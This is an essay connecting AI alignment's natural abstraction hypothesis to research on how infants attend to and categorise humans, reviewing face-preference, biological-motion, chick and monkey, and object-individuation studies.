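# From noticing people to a concept of humans that care could track

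## The question and the ideas it rests on

Human infants look at faces, animals and things that move by themselves from very early in life, but it is harder to tell what this shows about their concepts. Suppose a baby stares at its mother's face, then at a cat, then at a cartoon with two big eyes. It may have put its mother in one class and the other two in another, put all three in the same class, or simply looked at whatever had eyes without classing anything. An observer would see the same staring in each case, so the staring alone wouldn't show whether the baby had classed any of them as human.

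The answer matters to people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. Some hope that any capable learner will find the concept "human" because it is so useful for predicting the world. An AI that learned to care for people from human examples would then care about actual people, and not about a similar category such as things with faces. Infants are among the least experienced learners, so their early attention to people looks like evidence for this hope, though how good the evidence is depends on what they are attending to.

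### Natural abstractions

The idea behind the hope comes from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, who uses the example of a tree in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A complete physical description of a forest would give the position of every molecule, but it wouldn't identify which molecules make up a tree. Almost none of this detail matters to anything far away, because noise in the air between a tree and an observer hides the exact arrangement of the tree's cells. Only a short summary survives, and "tree" is that summary. It contains whatever you can learn from one tree about other trees elsewhere.

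Wentworth calls a concept of this kind a natural abstraction. No real learner can track every molecule, so every real learner has a reason to use such summaries. Different learners should also arrive at much the same summaries, because the world determines which information is lost to noise. Wentworth cited as evidence neural networks of various designs, trained only to predict their data, in which a single neuron or a simple combination of a few neurons responds to trees.

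The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that capable learners, human or artificial, converge on largely the same abstractions. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Wentworth split it into three claims: many kinds of mind converge, they converge mostly on the abstractions humans already use, and those abstractions come from information that stays relevant at a distance. Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, minds might converge on an abstraction that humans have no word for.

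A mathematical version exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ carries no further news about X₂, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
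- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to fix Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. It can be estimated from any large chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk are independent of those in a distant one. If Alice's variable meets both conditions, she can compute it from any variable of Bob's that mediates between X₁ and X₂. This is because anything X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's variable, and Alice's variable is something they share. No other kind of variable has this guarantee, because Bob could always choose X₁ itself as his variable. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. It does not show that a natural latent exists for any given pair of observations, and often none does.

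An example is a creature half hidden by a hedge, where X₁ is its hand and X₂ is its face. "Animate" passes the redundancy test, since either part alone shows that the creature is animate. It does badly on mediation, because someone who knows only that the creature is animate would still learn from the hand whether to expect a snout. "Human" does much better, though not perfectly, since a wrinkled hand hints at a wrinkled face. A learner that stopped at "animate" would therefore miss information it could use, which is a reason to expect it to move on eventually, but not a reason to expect it to have done so by the age of three months.

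In 2020, Wentworth thought it pretty obvious that "human" is a natural abstraction, because the concept summarises what you can learn from one human about humans far away. The same is true of "mammal", though more loosely, since a cat also has a heart, sleeps and avoids pain. The theory that might predict which of these nested concepts a given learner reaches, and when, is unfinished. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth describes natural latents as a foothold, with more work still to do.

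The argument drew on how babies learn words before anyone added their attention to people. A baby learns what "apple" means from one or two examples. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth roughly estimates that picking the right rule out of all possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images would take something like 2 to the power of a million examples. Most of the sorting must therefore be done before the baby learns the word. This is a fair argument that infants already have some candidate concepts for words to attach to, but it leaves open which ones they have and whether "human" is among them in the first year.

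### Why care needs something to aim at

A learner can care only about things it represents in some way. Wentworth develops this idea in *The Pointers Problem*. A person can want a stranger they will never meet to be happy, and want the happiness to be real, not a grimace that looks like a smile. The person will never observe that happiness, so their desire is about something in their model of the world. They may even want ghosts to be happy, in which case probably nothing in the real world corresponds to what they care about.

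To help people, an AI has to work out which things in its own model match the things people care about. If "human" is a natural abstraction, the AI already has the concept and can make the match easily. Natural-abstraction optimism is the hope that care could attach to real humans without much distortion because learners share the concept "human". If the AI has instead learned something like "thing that looks and talks like a human", it will care about whatever fits that description, including a good enough imitation.

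In 2020 Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. If they did, he gave a 10–20% chance that further training on data about what people want would latch on to that representation. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, and his overall estimate for "alignment by default", meaning aligned AI without any special method for producing it, was about 10%, and perhaps half that in the long run. The 10–20% estimate is low because data about what people want are only a proxy for what they want. The data have to be good enough to point the system at human values, but noisy enough that it never learns to predict the data-gathering process instead. Wentworth allowed that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

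He later said that he had blurred two claims in the essay. One is that the things humans value are natural abstractions, and the other is that human values are themselves a natural abstraction. His 70% was for the first claim together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he had since raised it to at least 85%. He was agnostic about the second. The infant evidence bears on the first claim, because other people are among the things humans value. However, a critic commenting on *The Plan* doubts that concepts such as love would come naturally to an AI.

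### Attention, category, concept, care

An infant might respond to the people around it in four ways. It might attend to them, and it might sort them into a category, treating them as more like one another than like anything outside it. It might also have a concept of them that guides its inferences about unseen and odd cases, and it might care about whatever falls under that concept. Much of the infant evidence is about attention, but the optimistic argument depends on this kind of care. Other creatures show that an animal can do some of these things without the others.

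An animal needs hardly any mind to have its attention tuned to a single species. *Biology and Behaviour of Aedes aegypti in the Human Environment* describes a small cluster in this mosquito's brain that responds strongly to human odour and barely to the odour of other animals. The cluster is tuned to decanal and undecanal, two chemicals derived from lipids in human skin. In *Primacy of Human Odors Over Visual and Heat Cues in Inducing Landing*, Sumner and Cardé (2022) found that females landed more often on a source of skin odour without a visual cue than on a target that was visible, warm, or both. These landings were false positives, since the odour source was not a human. Whether the mosquito has a category of humans is debatable, but its behaviour only requires it to treat them as alike in smell.

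Pigeons and monkeys can both learn to sort new pictures by whether they show people. In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland rewarded pigeons for pecking at photographs with people in them, but not at photographs without. The birds then sorted photographs they had never seen. Pusch, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain*, treat this transfer to new cases as the hallmark of categorisation. In *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, D'Amato and Van Sant (1988) trained seven capuchins on slides with and without people. After practice with between 20 and 100 examples, the monkeys sorted new slides at first sight.

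It would be rash to credit any of these animals with a concept of a human being. Pictures of people look alike, and *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization*, which compares humans with macaques, points out that visual likeness may be enough to pass such tests. Some of the capuchins' responses seem to have depended on stray features such as the colour red. Pigeons can also learn more than one grouping at a time. In an experiment that Pusch and colleagues describe, the birds learned to tell people, flowers, cars and chairs apart while also learning to group people with flowers and cars with chairs. So a learner that passes a test for "human" may still use a much wider class in another task.

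A concept also allows knowledge about a kind to be extended to new members. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026) gives the example of a child who knows that one dog barks and expects other dogs to bark. Unusual cases are a harder test of whether a creature has a concept. In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, Allen and Hauser propose experiments on how animals behave towards dead members of their own species, to find out whether a concept guides the behaviour. This is a good test because a dead animal still looks much like a living one, so another animal has grounds to expect something different from it only if it knows more about its companions than how they look.

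A rich concept of humans can exist without care for them. A swindler needs an excellent concept of humans, including their hopes and private fears, and uses it to steal their money. Wentworth similarly thought it likely that an AI would represent what humans value, but unlikely that ordinary training would make it pursue that.

### Which category?

The word "human" also hides several candidates. A baby that sorts people together might be using any of these:

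- a thing with a face;
- an animate thing, that is, something living that moves itself;
- an agent, meaning anything it treats as acting towards a goal, which takes in robots and animated shapes;
- a person, a being with thoughts and plans of its own, whatever its species;
- a member of *Homo sapiens*.

These five differ in extension, the set of things each applies to. All five apply to a parent who is awake, moving and facing the cot, so we can't use a baby's fondness for looking at its parents to decide between them, though we can use less ordinary cases.

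| Test case | Face | Animate | Agent | Person | *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | yes | yes | yes | disputed | no |
| Doll | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Faceless robot reaching for a cup | no | no | yes | disputed | no |
| Cartoon character chasing a ball | yes | no | yes | only in the story | no |
| Sleeping human | yes | yes | not just now | yes | yes |
| Human with the face hidden | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

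The dog, doll, robot and cartoon test whether a category includes things that don't belong in it (false positives), while the sleeping human and the human with a hidden face test whether it misses someone who does (false negatives). Hardly anything in a nursery distinguishes "person" from *Homo sapiens*, and experiments on babies are unlikely to distinguish them either.

A baby could make a few mistakes at the edges of the category and still have it. When the AXRP host raised the old habit of calling whales fish, Wentworth answered that a category can have a definite centre and shape without a sharp border, and that whales sit near the edge of both fish and mammals. This reply works well for prediction, where whales are a small part of the total, but less well for care, because a sleeping human needs care as much as a waking one, even if the sleeping one is near the edge of the baby's category.

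There are two ways to read an infant's early attention to people. It may show that the category "human" is easy to find. Newborns see poorly and have almost no experience, so if even they single people out, the boundary around humans must be prominent, and a learner with far more data should find it too. Or the attention may reflect only a broad category of animate things or agents, with people at its centre because they are what babies mostly meet. The concept "human" would then come later, with experience and perhaps with language. If the first reading is right, infants should distinguish people from dogs and robots early on, and should still recognise a person as a person when the face is out of sight. If the second is right, they should group dogs and robots with people.

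Evolution complicates both. If evolution built in the attention to people, what a newborn prefers to look at reflects what was useful to its ancestors, and is a poor guide to what a learner without those ancestors would find. However, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes has a model in which a crude built-in detector then trains a richer concept.

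## What newborns prefer to look at

Newborns have had almost no time to learn about people, so what they attend to is the best available clue to what evolution built in. They can't point, reach or follow instructions, but researchers can measure how long they look at one thing rather than another.

### Measuring a preference

Most of the studies use a method called preferential looking. Di Giorgio's doctoral thesis from the University of Padua, *How the Adult Social Brain Becomes the Way It Is*, describes a typical version. The baby sits on an experimenter's lap, 30 cm from a large screen, and a flickering red light draws its eyes to the middle. Two pictures then appear, one on each side, and stay until the baby has looked away for more than ten seconds. The experimenter repeats the trial with the sides swapped, because some babies favour the left or the right. Coders who don't know which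 picture was where then go through the video frame by frame and add up the looking time. If the babies as a group reliably spend more than half of that time on one picture, they prefer it.

Babies who prefer one picture to another can tell the two apart, but babies with no preference may still be able to, just as someone who likes tea and coffee equally can taste the difference. Researchers test for this with habituation. They show one picture until the baby loses interest, then pair it with a new one. If the baby now looks longer at the new picture, it must have noticed the difference.

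Testing newborns limits the role of learning but doesn't remove it. *Neural Pathways of Visual Face Recognition Immediately After Birth* describes brain recordings from 11 babies who were about five hours old on average. Their brains responded differently to a woman's face they had seen for one minute than to the faces of women they had never seen. Most newborns in preference studies are one to four days old and have seen a good deal of their parents and the hospital staff. Keeping babies in the dark to rule out this learning would be unethical.

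Chicks offer a way round this, because they can see and walk within hours of hatching. For *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005), Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato hatched eggs in total darkness. Two hours later they put each chick on a slow treadmill, still in the dark, because earlier work had shown that exercise helps a chick's built-in preferences develop. They then placed the chick in an 80 cm runway with a screen at each end and timed how long it stayed near each screen over six minutes. The displays were practically the first things the chick had ever seen, so it couldn't have learned to like them. When chicks and babies show the same preference, it becomes more plausible that babies are born with it, but a result from another species can't prove that.

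### Human and monkey faces

Newborns look longer at faces than at most other patterns. In *Is the face-perception system human-specific at birth?*, Di Giorgio, Leo and Simion (2012) ran three experiments to test whether this interest is in human faces or in faces generally. Di Giorgio's thesis describes the experiments in detail. The experimenters used grey photographs of human and monkey faces, matched for contrast, brightness and coarse detail, and removed the fur from the monkeys' cheeks. The main remaining difference was that only the human eyes had a dark centre surrounded by white.

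In one experiment, 12 newborns saw a human face and a monkey face side by side. They looked at the human face for 33.2 seconds on average and at the monkey face for 32.5, and only five of the 12 looked longer at the human face. Fourteen other newborns were habituated to one of the two faces and then spent about two-thirds of their looking time on the unfamiliar one, so newborns can tell the species apart. Another 12 saw a monkey face upright and upside down, and looked at the upright one for 38.7 seconds and the inverted one for 25.5. Newborns also prefer upright human faces to inverted ones.

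Di Giorgio and colleagues concluded that newborns perceive human and monkey faces in a similar way. The thesis goes further and places both in a single "face category" at birth, which the results can't support. Turning a face upside down moves the eyes into the lower half of the picture, so a baby that only preferred patterns with more features at the top would also choose the upright monkey. The samples were also small, and a slight preference for humans could easily go undetected with 12 babies.

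Heron-Delaney, Wirth and Pascalis (2011), in *Infants' knowledge of their own species*, did find a preference for humans. They showed infants pictures of humans alongside gorillas or monkeys, and newborns looked longer at the human faces. The results probably conflict because of the pictures used. Di Giorgio points out that these primates still had their fur, which looked very different from human skin, and that the pictures had not been matched for contrast. Newborns could therefore have preferred one picture to the other without comparing the faces.

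Heron-Delaney and colleagues thought instead that newborns had learned something about human faces in their first few days. This is possible, because newborns quickly learn a single face. But if learning fully explained the preference, older newborns should show more of it than younger ones. With the matched pictures, Di Giorgio found almost no link between a baby's age in hours and its preference (a correlation of 0.06). This is weak evidence, since it comes from 12 babies aged one to three days.

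A further result from Heron-Delaney and colleagues is evidence against an inborn interest in humans as such. When the pictures showed head and body together, newborns no longer preferred the human to the monkey, so their preference had been for a certain kind of face. Infants of three and a half and six months preferred humans whether they saw the head, the body or both.

Fur still matters, because bare skin is a real difference between people and monkeys that a learner can use. The matched pictures show only that newborns have no clear preference for the layout of a human face over a monkey's. They don't show whether a newborn in a room with its mother and a macaque would look more at its mother.

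### The change by three months

By three months, infants do prefer human faces, even when the pictures are matched. Di Giorgio and Simion (2013), in *The face perception system becomes species-specific at three months*, tracked the eye movements of infants that age and found that they preferred the human face and concentrated on its eyes. The thesis reports a test of this kind with 12 infants, who looked at the human for 36.7 seconds and at the monkey for 20.4.

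The thesis also reports tests that varied the eyes within human faces. The table shows the share of looking time spent on the first picture in each pair, where 50% means no preference. Each percentage comes from a separate group of 12 infants.

| Pair of pictures | Newborns | Three-month-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Human face / monkey face | 50% | 62.5% |
| Upright monkey face / same face inverted | 59% | – |
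| Normal face / inverted face with the eyes at the bottom but the right way up | 59.7% | – |
| Normal face / same face with the eyes in place but wrongly oriented | 47.7% | 55.8% |

Newborns noticed when the eyes moved to the bottom of the face, but showed no preference between normal eyes and wrongly oriented ones. Three-month-olds preferred the normal eyes, so by then they seem to know more about what a face should look like.

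Even three-month-olds who prefer human faces may not be picking out humans. In *Preference for human eyes in human infants*, Di Giorgio and Simion (2014) replaced the eyes in pictures of chimpanzees and Barbary macaques with human eyes, then paired each altered face with the original. Newborns showed no preference, but infants of three, six, nine and twelve months all preferred the face with human eyes. Since they preferred human eyes even on another species, at least part of the three-month-olds' interest in human faces could be an interest in the eyes alone.

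The change also seems to depend on which faces a baby sees. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* (Simion and Di Giorgio, 2015) reports that newborns don't prefer faces from their own ethnic group, while infants a few months older do. Infants also begin to prefer faces of one sex at about three months, which the thesis links to the sex of their main carer. So the process that leads babies to prefer human faces to monkey faces goes on to make them prefer some human faces to others. There would be no obvious reason for this if infants were simply discovering which things are human. But a baby could prefer familiar-looking people and still class other people with them, and looking times can't rule that out.

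According to *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, most studies with still pictures find that the newborn preference for faces fades between one and three months, and that a consistent preference returns only after three and a half months. The dip may not be real, because infants of that age are hard to test and their changing moods may hide a preference. If it is real, the later preference may come from a different mechanism rather than a gradual sharpening of the preference babies are born with.

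### Movement

Faces help living things stand out, but a newborn may see little of a face from across the room. Movement is another cue. To study it separately, researchers use point-light displays, which reduce a moving animal to about a dozen dots at its joints. Adults watching the dots see a person or an animal walking, although any single frame looks like scattered points.

*Three Months-Old' Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline* (Lisboa, Basso and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier studies of two-day-old babies. The babies looked longer at a point-light hen than at a rigid moving object or the same hen upside down. They are unlikely to have learned this preference from seeing hens. However, they had no preference between a coherent walker and a scrambled one, in which each dot follows its usual path but starts from the wrong place. Adults see no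 body in the scrambled version. Newborns apparently respond to the way the dots move, whether or not the dots form the shape of an animal.

Vallortigara and colleagues found the same pattern in their dark-hatched chicks. They tested 765 birds, about 95 for each pair of displays, so a lack of preference in these chicks is stronger evidence than a lack of preference in 12 babies. The chicks stayed closer to a walking hen than to a rotating hen-shaped set of dots or to dots moving at random. They also preferred a scrambled hen to either of these, and showed no preference between the scrambled hen and the walking hen. They approached a walking cat, a potential predator, as readily as a walking hen.

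The hen, the cat and the scrambled hen all move in a way that Vallortigara and colleagues call semi-rigid. The dots on one part of a leg keep the same distance from each other, while their distance from the dots on the body changes. Nearly all walking vertebrates move like this, so a chick that responds to this motion will find animals in general.

Even simpler cues may be enough. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* (Lemaire and Vallortigara, 2022) reviews experiments with single objects that have no limbs. Chicks preferred an object that started moving by itself to one that something else had pushed, and an object that changed speed to one that moved steadily. Human newborns can also tell self-propelled objects from pushed ones. These cues are signs that an object has its own source of energy, and both a parent and a wind-up toy could produce them.

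Newborns don't always look longer at biological motion, though. Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007), in *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions*, used the two-thirds power law, which describes how people's hands slow down on the tight parts of a curve as they draw it. If v is the hand's speed and κ is the curvature, then v = k·κ^(−1/3), where k is a constant. (The "two-thirds" comes from writing the same law in terms of angular speed.) A dot that obeys the law moves steadily round a circle but slows at the narrow ends of an ellipse. The researchers made non-biological versions by swapping the two speed patterns, so that the dot on the circle sped up and slowed down while the dot on the ellipse kept a constant speed.

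Méary and colleagues showed each baby two dots on separate screens for about a minute, one with biological movement and one with non-biological movement. The babies looked at the non-biological one for 26.1 seconds and at the biological one for 20.5. The effect was small, explaining 4% of the variation in looking time, and only 51 of the original 84 babies gave usable data. The researchers suggest that the odd movement may have surprised the babies or been harder for their eyes to follow.

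This makes the rest of the looking evidence harder to interpret. In the hen study, longer looking at living movement counts as a sign that babies are drawn to it, while in the dot study, longer looking at unnatural movement may be a sign that they expected the natural kind. Both results show that newborns notice the difference, but we can't tell how they interpret it from the direction of the preference alone.

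The later development of this preference is just as puzzling. Lisboa and colleagues showed infants a human walker made of moving dots, either coherent or scrambled. Three-month-olds preferred the coherent walker, but five- and seven-month-olds had no preference. Other experiments show that older infants are better at seeing the dots as a whole body, so they had probably lost interest in the coherent walker rather than the ability to recognize it.

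### Chicks and monkeys with no experience of faces

*The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) summarises a long series of studies in which newly hatched chicks preferred a stuffed jungle fowl to a red box. The chicks liked the head alone about as much as the whole bird, and were content with a fowl whose parts experimenters had rearranged. They were equally attracted to a stuffed duck and a stuffed polecat. A polecat's head resembles a hen's only broadly, in having two eyes above something that sticks out, but that seems to be enough to attract chicks.

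Rosa Salva and colleagues showed chicks and human newborns the same two pictures, a human face and visual noise with the same colours and the same mix of coarse and fine detail. Babies looked longer at the face, and chicks approached it and stayed near it. The chicks had never seen a face of any kind, so learning can't explain their attraction. Evolution can't have given chicks an interest in human faces in particular, either.

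Monkeys are much closer relatives of ours. Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, raised infant monkeys for six to 24 months without letting them see a face. When they were then shown photographs, they were drawn equally to human and monkey faces, and could tell individual faces apart in both species. If they had been born with an image of their own species, they should have preferred the monkey faces. *Face processing in animal models*, a later review, notes that rhesus macaques strongly prefer faces of their own species by three months, but interprets studies of rhesus infants raised without faces as further evidence of a coarse early representation that experience then refines.

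These results are in some tension with a Harvard study of macaques that had also grown up without seeing faces. According to Neuroscience News' *Face Value*, those monkeys lacked key brain areas that normally handle face recognition. Both findings can be true if the early attraction to faces relies on another part of the brain. That would suggest an animal can be drawn to faces before it has much of the machinery for recognising them.

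### A face detector or a general bias

Researchers disagree about what in a face attracts a newborn. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed a built-in detector called Conspec, short for "conspecific", a member of one's own species. As Rosa Salva and colleagues describe it, Conspec works below the cortex and holds a very rough template of three dark blobs in a triangle on an oval. A separate system then learns what particular faces look like.

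*Why Faces Are Not Special to Newborns* and Simion and Di Giorgio's review argue instead that no such template exists. A newborn's immature visual system favours certain patterns, and faces happen to fit them. These include top-heavy patterns, which have more elements in the upper half, and congruent patterns, which have more elements in the wider part of their outline. A face is congruent because its wider upper part contains two eyes and its narrower chin end only a mouth. Newborns prefer both kinds of pattern even when they are geometric shapes that look nothing like a face.

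The most informative experiments compared top-heavy patterns with faces or face-like patterns. Newborns preferred three blobs scattered at random in the upper half of an outline to three blobs arranged like a face. They also preferred a scrambled face with its features crowded at the top to a real face. If they were matching what they saw to a template of a face, they should have preferred the other picture in both experiments. Simion and Di Giorgio also cite a computer model of two-eyed vision, tested on a robot, that reproduced newborns' bias towards faces without storing any image of a face. But by three months, infants prefer a real face to a top-heavy scrambled one, so general biases can't explain their preference at that age.

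Some evidence for a detector comes from an experiment with reversed contrast. When the blobs are light and the background is dark, as in a photographic negative, newborns no longer prefer an upright facelike pattern to an inverted one. The upright pattern is still just as top-heavy, so a bias towards top-heaviness should still produce the preference. A detector that responds to dark eyes on lighter skin would not, which fits the result. Simion and Di Giorgio reply that reversing the contrast may simply have made the patterns harder for newborns to tell apart. Chicks provide better evidence for a detector, because they approach facelike patterns regardless of how many features are in the upper half.

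Brain recordings have added to the dispute. In *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns*, Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2019) used scalp electrodes to record brain activity in babies one to four days old. The babies watched simple facelike patterns that faded in and out 0.8 times a second, and the researchers looked for brain activity with the same rhythm. Such a response is easy to pick out from background activity, which helps because newborns stay attentive only briefly. The response was stronger for upright patterns than for upside-down ones, and it seemed to come from areas that overlap with the adult face-processing network. Buiatti and colleagues took this as a sign that a specialised route through the cortex already works at birth.

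This is good evidence that the cortex takes part from the start, but it doesn't decide between the two explanations, because turning the pattern upside down also removes its top-heaviness. Overlap with the adult face areas doesn't help much either, because Simion and Di Giorgio report that in adults some of the same areas respond to top-heavy patterns that don't look like faces. Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, describe the evidence on face-selective brain responses at this age as mixed.

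Under either explanation, newborns would attend to monkeys as well as people. The general biases would also draw their attention to patterns that aren't faces. A detector with a three-blob template is more selective, but nothing in the template distinguishes humans from macaques.

### How a broad trigger finds the right species

Rosa Salva and colleagues point out that a crude detector is usually enough for a newborn to find its own kind, because most of the animate creatures around it are its carers and other members of its species. Suppose that 98 of every 100 faces a baby sees are human. A detector that responded to every face would then pick out a human 98% of the time, without any information about species. The same holds for a chick, which is far more likely to see a hen than a cat when it first looks around.

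A detector like this picks out an animal's own species only if those are the faces the animal sees, as Sugita's monkeys show. After their time without faces, Sugita let some of them see only human faces for a month, and others only monkey faces. Each group soon became good at telling apart faces of the species it had seen, but then had marked difficulty regaining that ability with the other species. The monkeys that saw human faces first had therefore specialised in human faces rather than those of their own species.

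With matched pictures, newborns noticed the difference between a human and a monkey but showed no sign of preferring either. This counts against the idea that the boundary around humans is so prominent that a learner with almost no experience sees it straight away. Looking times alone can't show whether newborns have a category of humans, though, since a baby can stare at something without categorizing it.

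## When infants sort humans from other animals

Researchers use two kinds of task to test whether infants have a category of humans, and don't just like looking at them. One compares how infants divide their looking between many pairs of pictures. The other tests whether infants use the difference between two things to work out how many are present. The picture tasks suggest that infants separate humans from other animals only in their second year, while the counting tasks suggest that they do so before their first birthday.

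### Comparing pairs of pictures

In *Visual object categorization in infancy*, Spriet, Abassi and colleagues (2022) collected 72 colour photographs, nine from each of eight categories. Four categories were animate: human faces, human bodies, animal faces and animal bodies. The other four were large natural objects, small natural objects, large artificial objects and small artificial objects. Infants aged four, ten and 19 months saw 36 pairs of pictures for five seconds each while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Twenty-eight pairs covered every combination of two different categories, and the other eight each showed two pictures from the same category.

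For each pair, the researchers calculated how unevenly the baby had looked:

D = |L − R| / (L + R)

L and R are the seconds the baby spends looking at the left and right pictures. D is 0 if the baby looks at both for equally long, and 1 if it looks at only one. The method assumes that two similar pictures hold a baby's attention about equally, so if infants have a category of animate things, D should be smaller for a parrot and a woman's face than for a parrot and a hammer. The same looking times can test any other way of grouping the pictures, and the researchers don't have to teach the baby a category first.

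The table shows how much larger D was, on average, for pairs that crossed a boundary than for pairs on the same side of it. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| Infants | Animate / inanimate | Human / other animal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (24 infants) | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| 4 months, pictures matched for size (24 other infants) | 0.076* | not significant |
| 10 months (24 infants) | 0.061* | 0.003 |
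| 19 months (25 infants) | 0.095* | 0.158* |

Ten-month-olds separated animate things from inanimate ones but gave no sign of separating humans from other animals. The 19-month-olds did both and also showed several narrower categories, including human bodies, animal bodies and animal faces.

At first, the four-month-olds showed no categories. They mostly looked at whichever picture was larger, more compact and less elongated. Spriet and colleagues then resized the objects so that each covered the same number of pixels, and showed them to a new group of four-month-olds. These infants did separate animate from inanimate things. The first group probably had this category too, but the size of the pictures had more influence on where they looked.

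Half of the animate pictures were faces, and Spriet and colleagues accept that faces may have contributed to this early category. However, the infants looked longer at human bodies whose faces they couldn't see than at animal bodies whose faces they could. A simple division into faces and everything else also fitted their looking less well, although it only narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). With 24 babies, that result leaves open how much the category depended on faces.

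Looking longer at humans and grouping them as a category did not go together at either age. Four-month-olds looked longer at human faces than at anything else, even when sizes were matched, but they didn't group them. They divided their looking between two human faces as unevenly as between a face and some other object. Spriet and colleagues suggest that the infants were attending to what made each face different. The 19-month-olds grouped humans but looked at them for less time than at other animals (1.89 seconds versus 2.32).

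Spriet and colleagues conclude that infants start with a broad and vague idea of what living things look like, which might work as a "life detector" for finding other people as well as predators and prey. On this view, infants form the category "human" by narrowing a wider one, rather than by starting with humans and extending the category to animals.

### Why 19 months may be too late

Spriet and colleagues tested small groups. They chose the number of infants, 24, arbitrarily, and checked afterwards that 18 would have been enough to detect the weakest category they found at 19 months. They could easily have missed a weaker category at ten months. But the human/animal difference at ten months was close to zero, with a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way, so it was probably smaller than the 0.158 found at 19 months. The two ages also differed significantly when compared directly, so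 something does seem to change between them.

But the change may be in the infants' interests. A ten-month-old who finds people and horses equally interesting will look at both for equally long, and D will be small however well the baby knows the difference. For every category that Spriet and colleagues found, infants preferred one side of the boundary. They point out that the method could also detect a category if some babies preferred humans and others preferred animals. It would still miss the category if each baby liked both equally.

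The test for a human category was also harder to pass than the test for an animate one. All 36 pairs provided information about the animate/inanimate boundary, but only ten involved two animate pictures, and only four of those paired a human with an animal. To pass, a baby also had to treat a woman's face and a body with no visible face as the same sort of thing.

The 19-month-olds showed narrower categories, but human faces were not among them. Toddlers who have spent a year and a half looking at people very likely do have a category of human faces. The method probably missed it because they preferred some faces to others, which made two faces count as "dissimilar" on this measure. If so, the method could also miss a category of humans in ten-month-olds.

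The number of infants excluded is a smaller worry. In the experiment with matched sizes, the researchers excluded 25 of the 49 infants they tested, nearly all because the babies hadn't looked at enough of the pictures. They repeated the analysis with looser rules and got the same results.

### A human category with cats in it

Younger infants can do better when the pictures are less varied. A familiarisation task works like habituation, but with several members of a category. A baby that sees a series of cats and then looks longer at a person than at a new cat has probably formed a category of cats that excludes people. Spriet and colleagues note that three- and four-month-olds can learn categories as narrow as "dog" this way, and that studies contrasting humans with a single other species have found a distinction well before 19 months.

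The distinction depends, however, on which the infants see first. In 2004, the psychologist Paul Quinn reported that infants who had seen animals treated a human as new, but infants who had seen humans did not treat an animal as new. *In Support of an Expert-Novice Difference in the Representation of Humans* describes a further test with three- and four-month-olds, who saw either humans or cats and then a new example of each. The infants extended their category from people to cats only when the pictures were upright and showed the whole body. They were therefore using the overall form of a person, which a cat resembled closely enough to be included.

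The "expert" in the title is the baby, who has seen far more people than cats. If that expertise explains the result, three months of looking at people gave these infants a human category that was too wide, though their cat category was narrow enough to exclude humans. This fits the idea that infants have a broad animate category with people at its centre.

A preference for looking at people could produce the same pattern. After seeing a series of cats, babies would look at the human both because it is new and because they prefer people. After a series of humans, that preference would compete with the novelty of the cat, and the two may cancel out. The lopsided result is therefore evidence about categories only if infants of this age don't already prefer looking at people. The last section described evidence that by three and a half months they prefer humans at least to monkeys.

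### Counting objects behind a screen

The best evidence for an earlier human category comes from studies of individuation, which means working out how many distinct things are present. Xu and Carey (1996) developed the standard task in *Infants' Metaphysics*. A toy duck comes out from one side of a screen and goes back, then a foam ball does the same on the other side. After several rounds, the experimenter removes the screen and reveals either both toys or only one. An adult would be surprised to see only one, because they would know that the duck and the ball are different objects. If babies reason the same way, they should look longer at the single toy.

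Ten-month-olds looked longer at two toys (10.3 seconds) than at one (7.3), and infants who hadn't seen the toys come and go had much the same preference (11.7 seconds against 8.3). Apparently the ten-month-olds hadn't inferred the number of objects from seeing a duck and then a ball. Another group saw both toys side by side before the rounds began, and these infants overcame their preference for two. So ten-month-olds could do the task when they had evidence from the toys' positions.

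The infants had also noticed that the toys were different. In another experiment, infants who saw a duck over and over became bored, while those who saw a duck and a ball in turn stayed interested. The babies may have treated the toys as a single thing that was duck-shaped at one moment and ball-shaped at another, much as a driver who sees a traffic light change from red to green doesn't conclude that there are two lights. Or they may have formed no view about how many toys there were.

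Twelve-month-olds passed when tested with a ball, a bottle, a cup and a book. They looked at one object for 8.7 seconds and at two for 7.7, even though they had started with a preference for two. Ten-month-olds failed with the same familiar objects. Van de Walle and colleagues (2000), in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, measured how persistently infants reached for an object they hadn't yet retrieved, and found the same change between 10 and 12 months.

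Xu and Carey explain this with the object-first hypothesis. They propose that before about 12 months, infants count with only one concept, "physical object", and use position and movement to tell objects apart. Concepts such as "duck" and "ball" come later. Such concepts are called sortals because they tell you what to count as one thing. For example, a pack of cards contains 52 cards but four suits.

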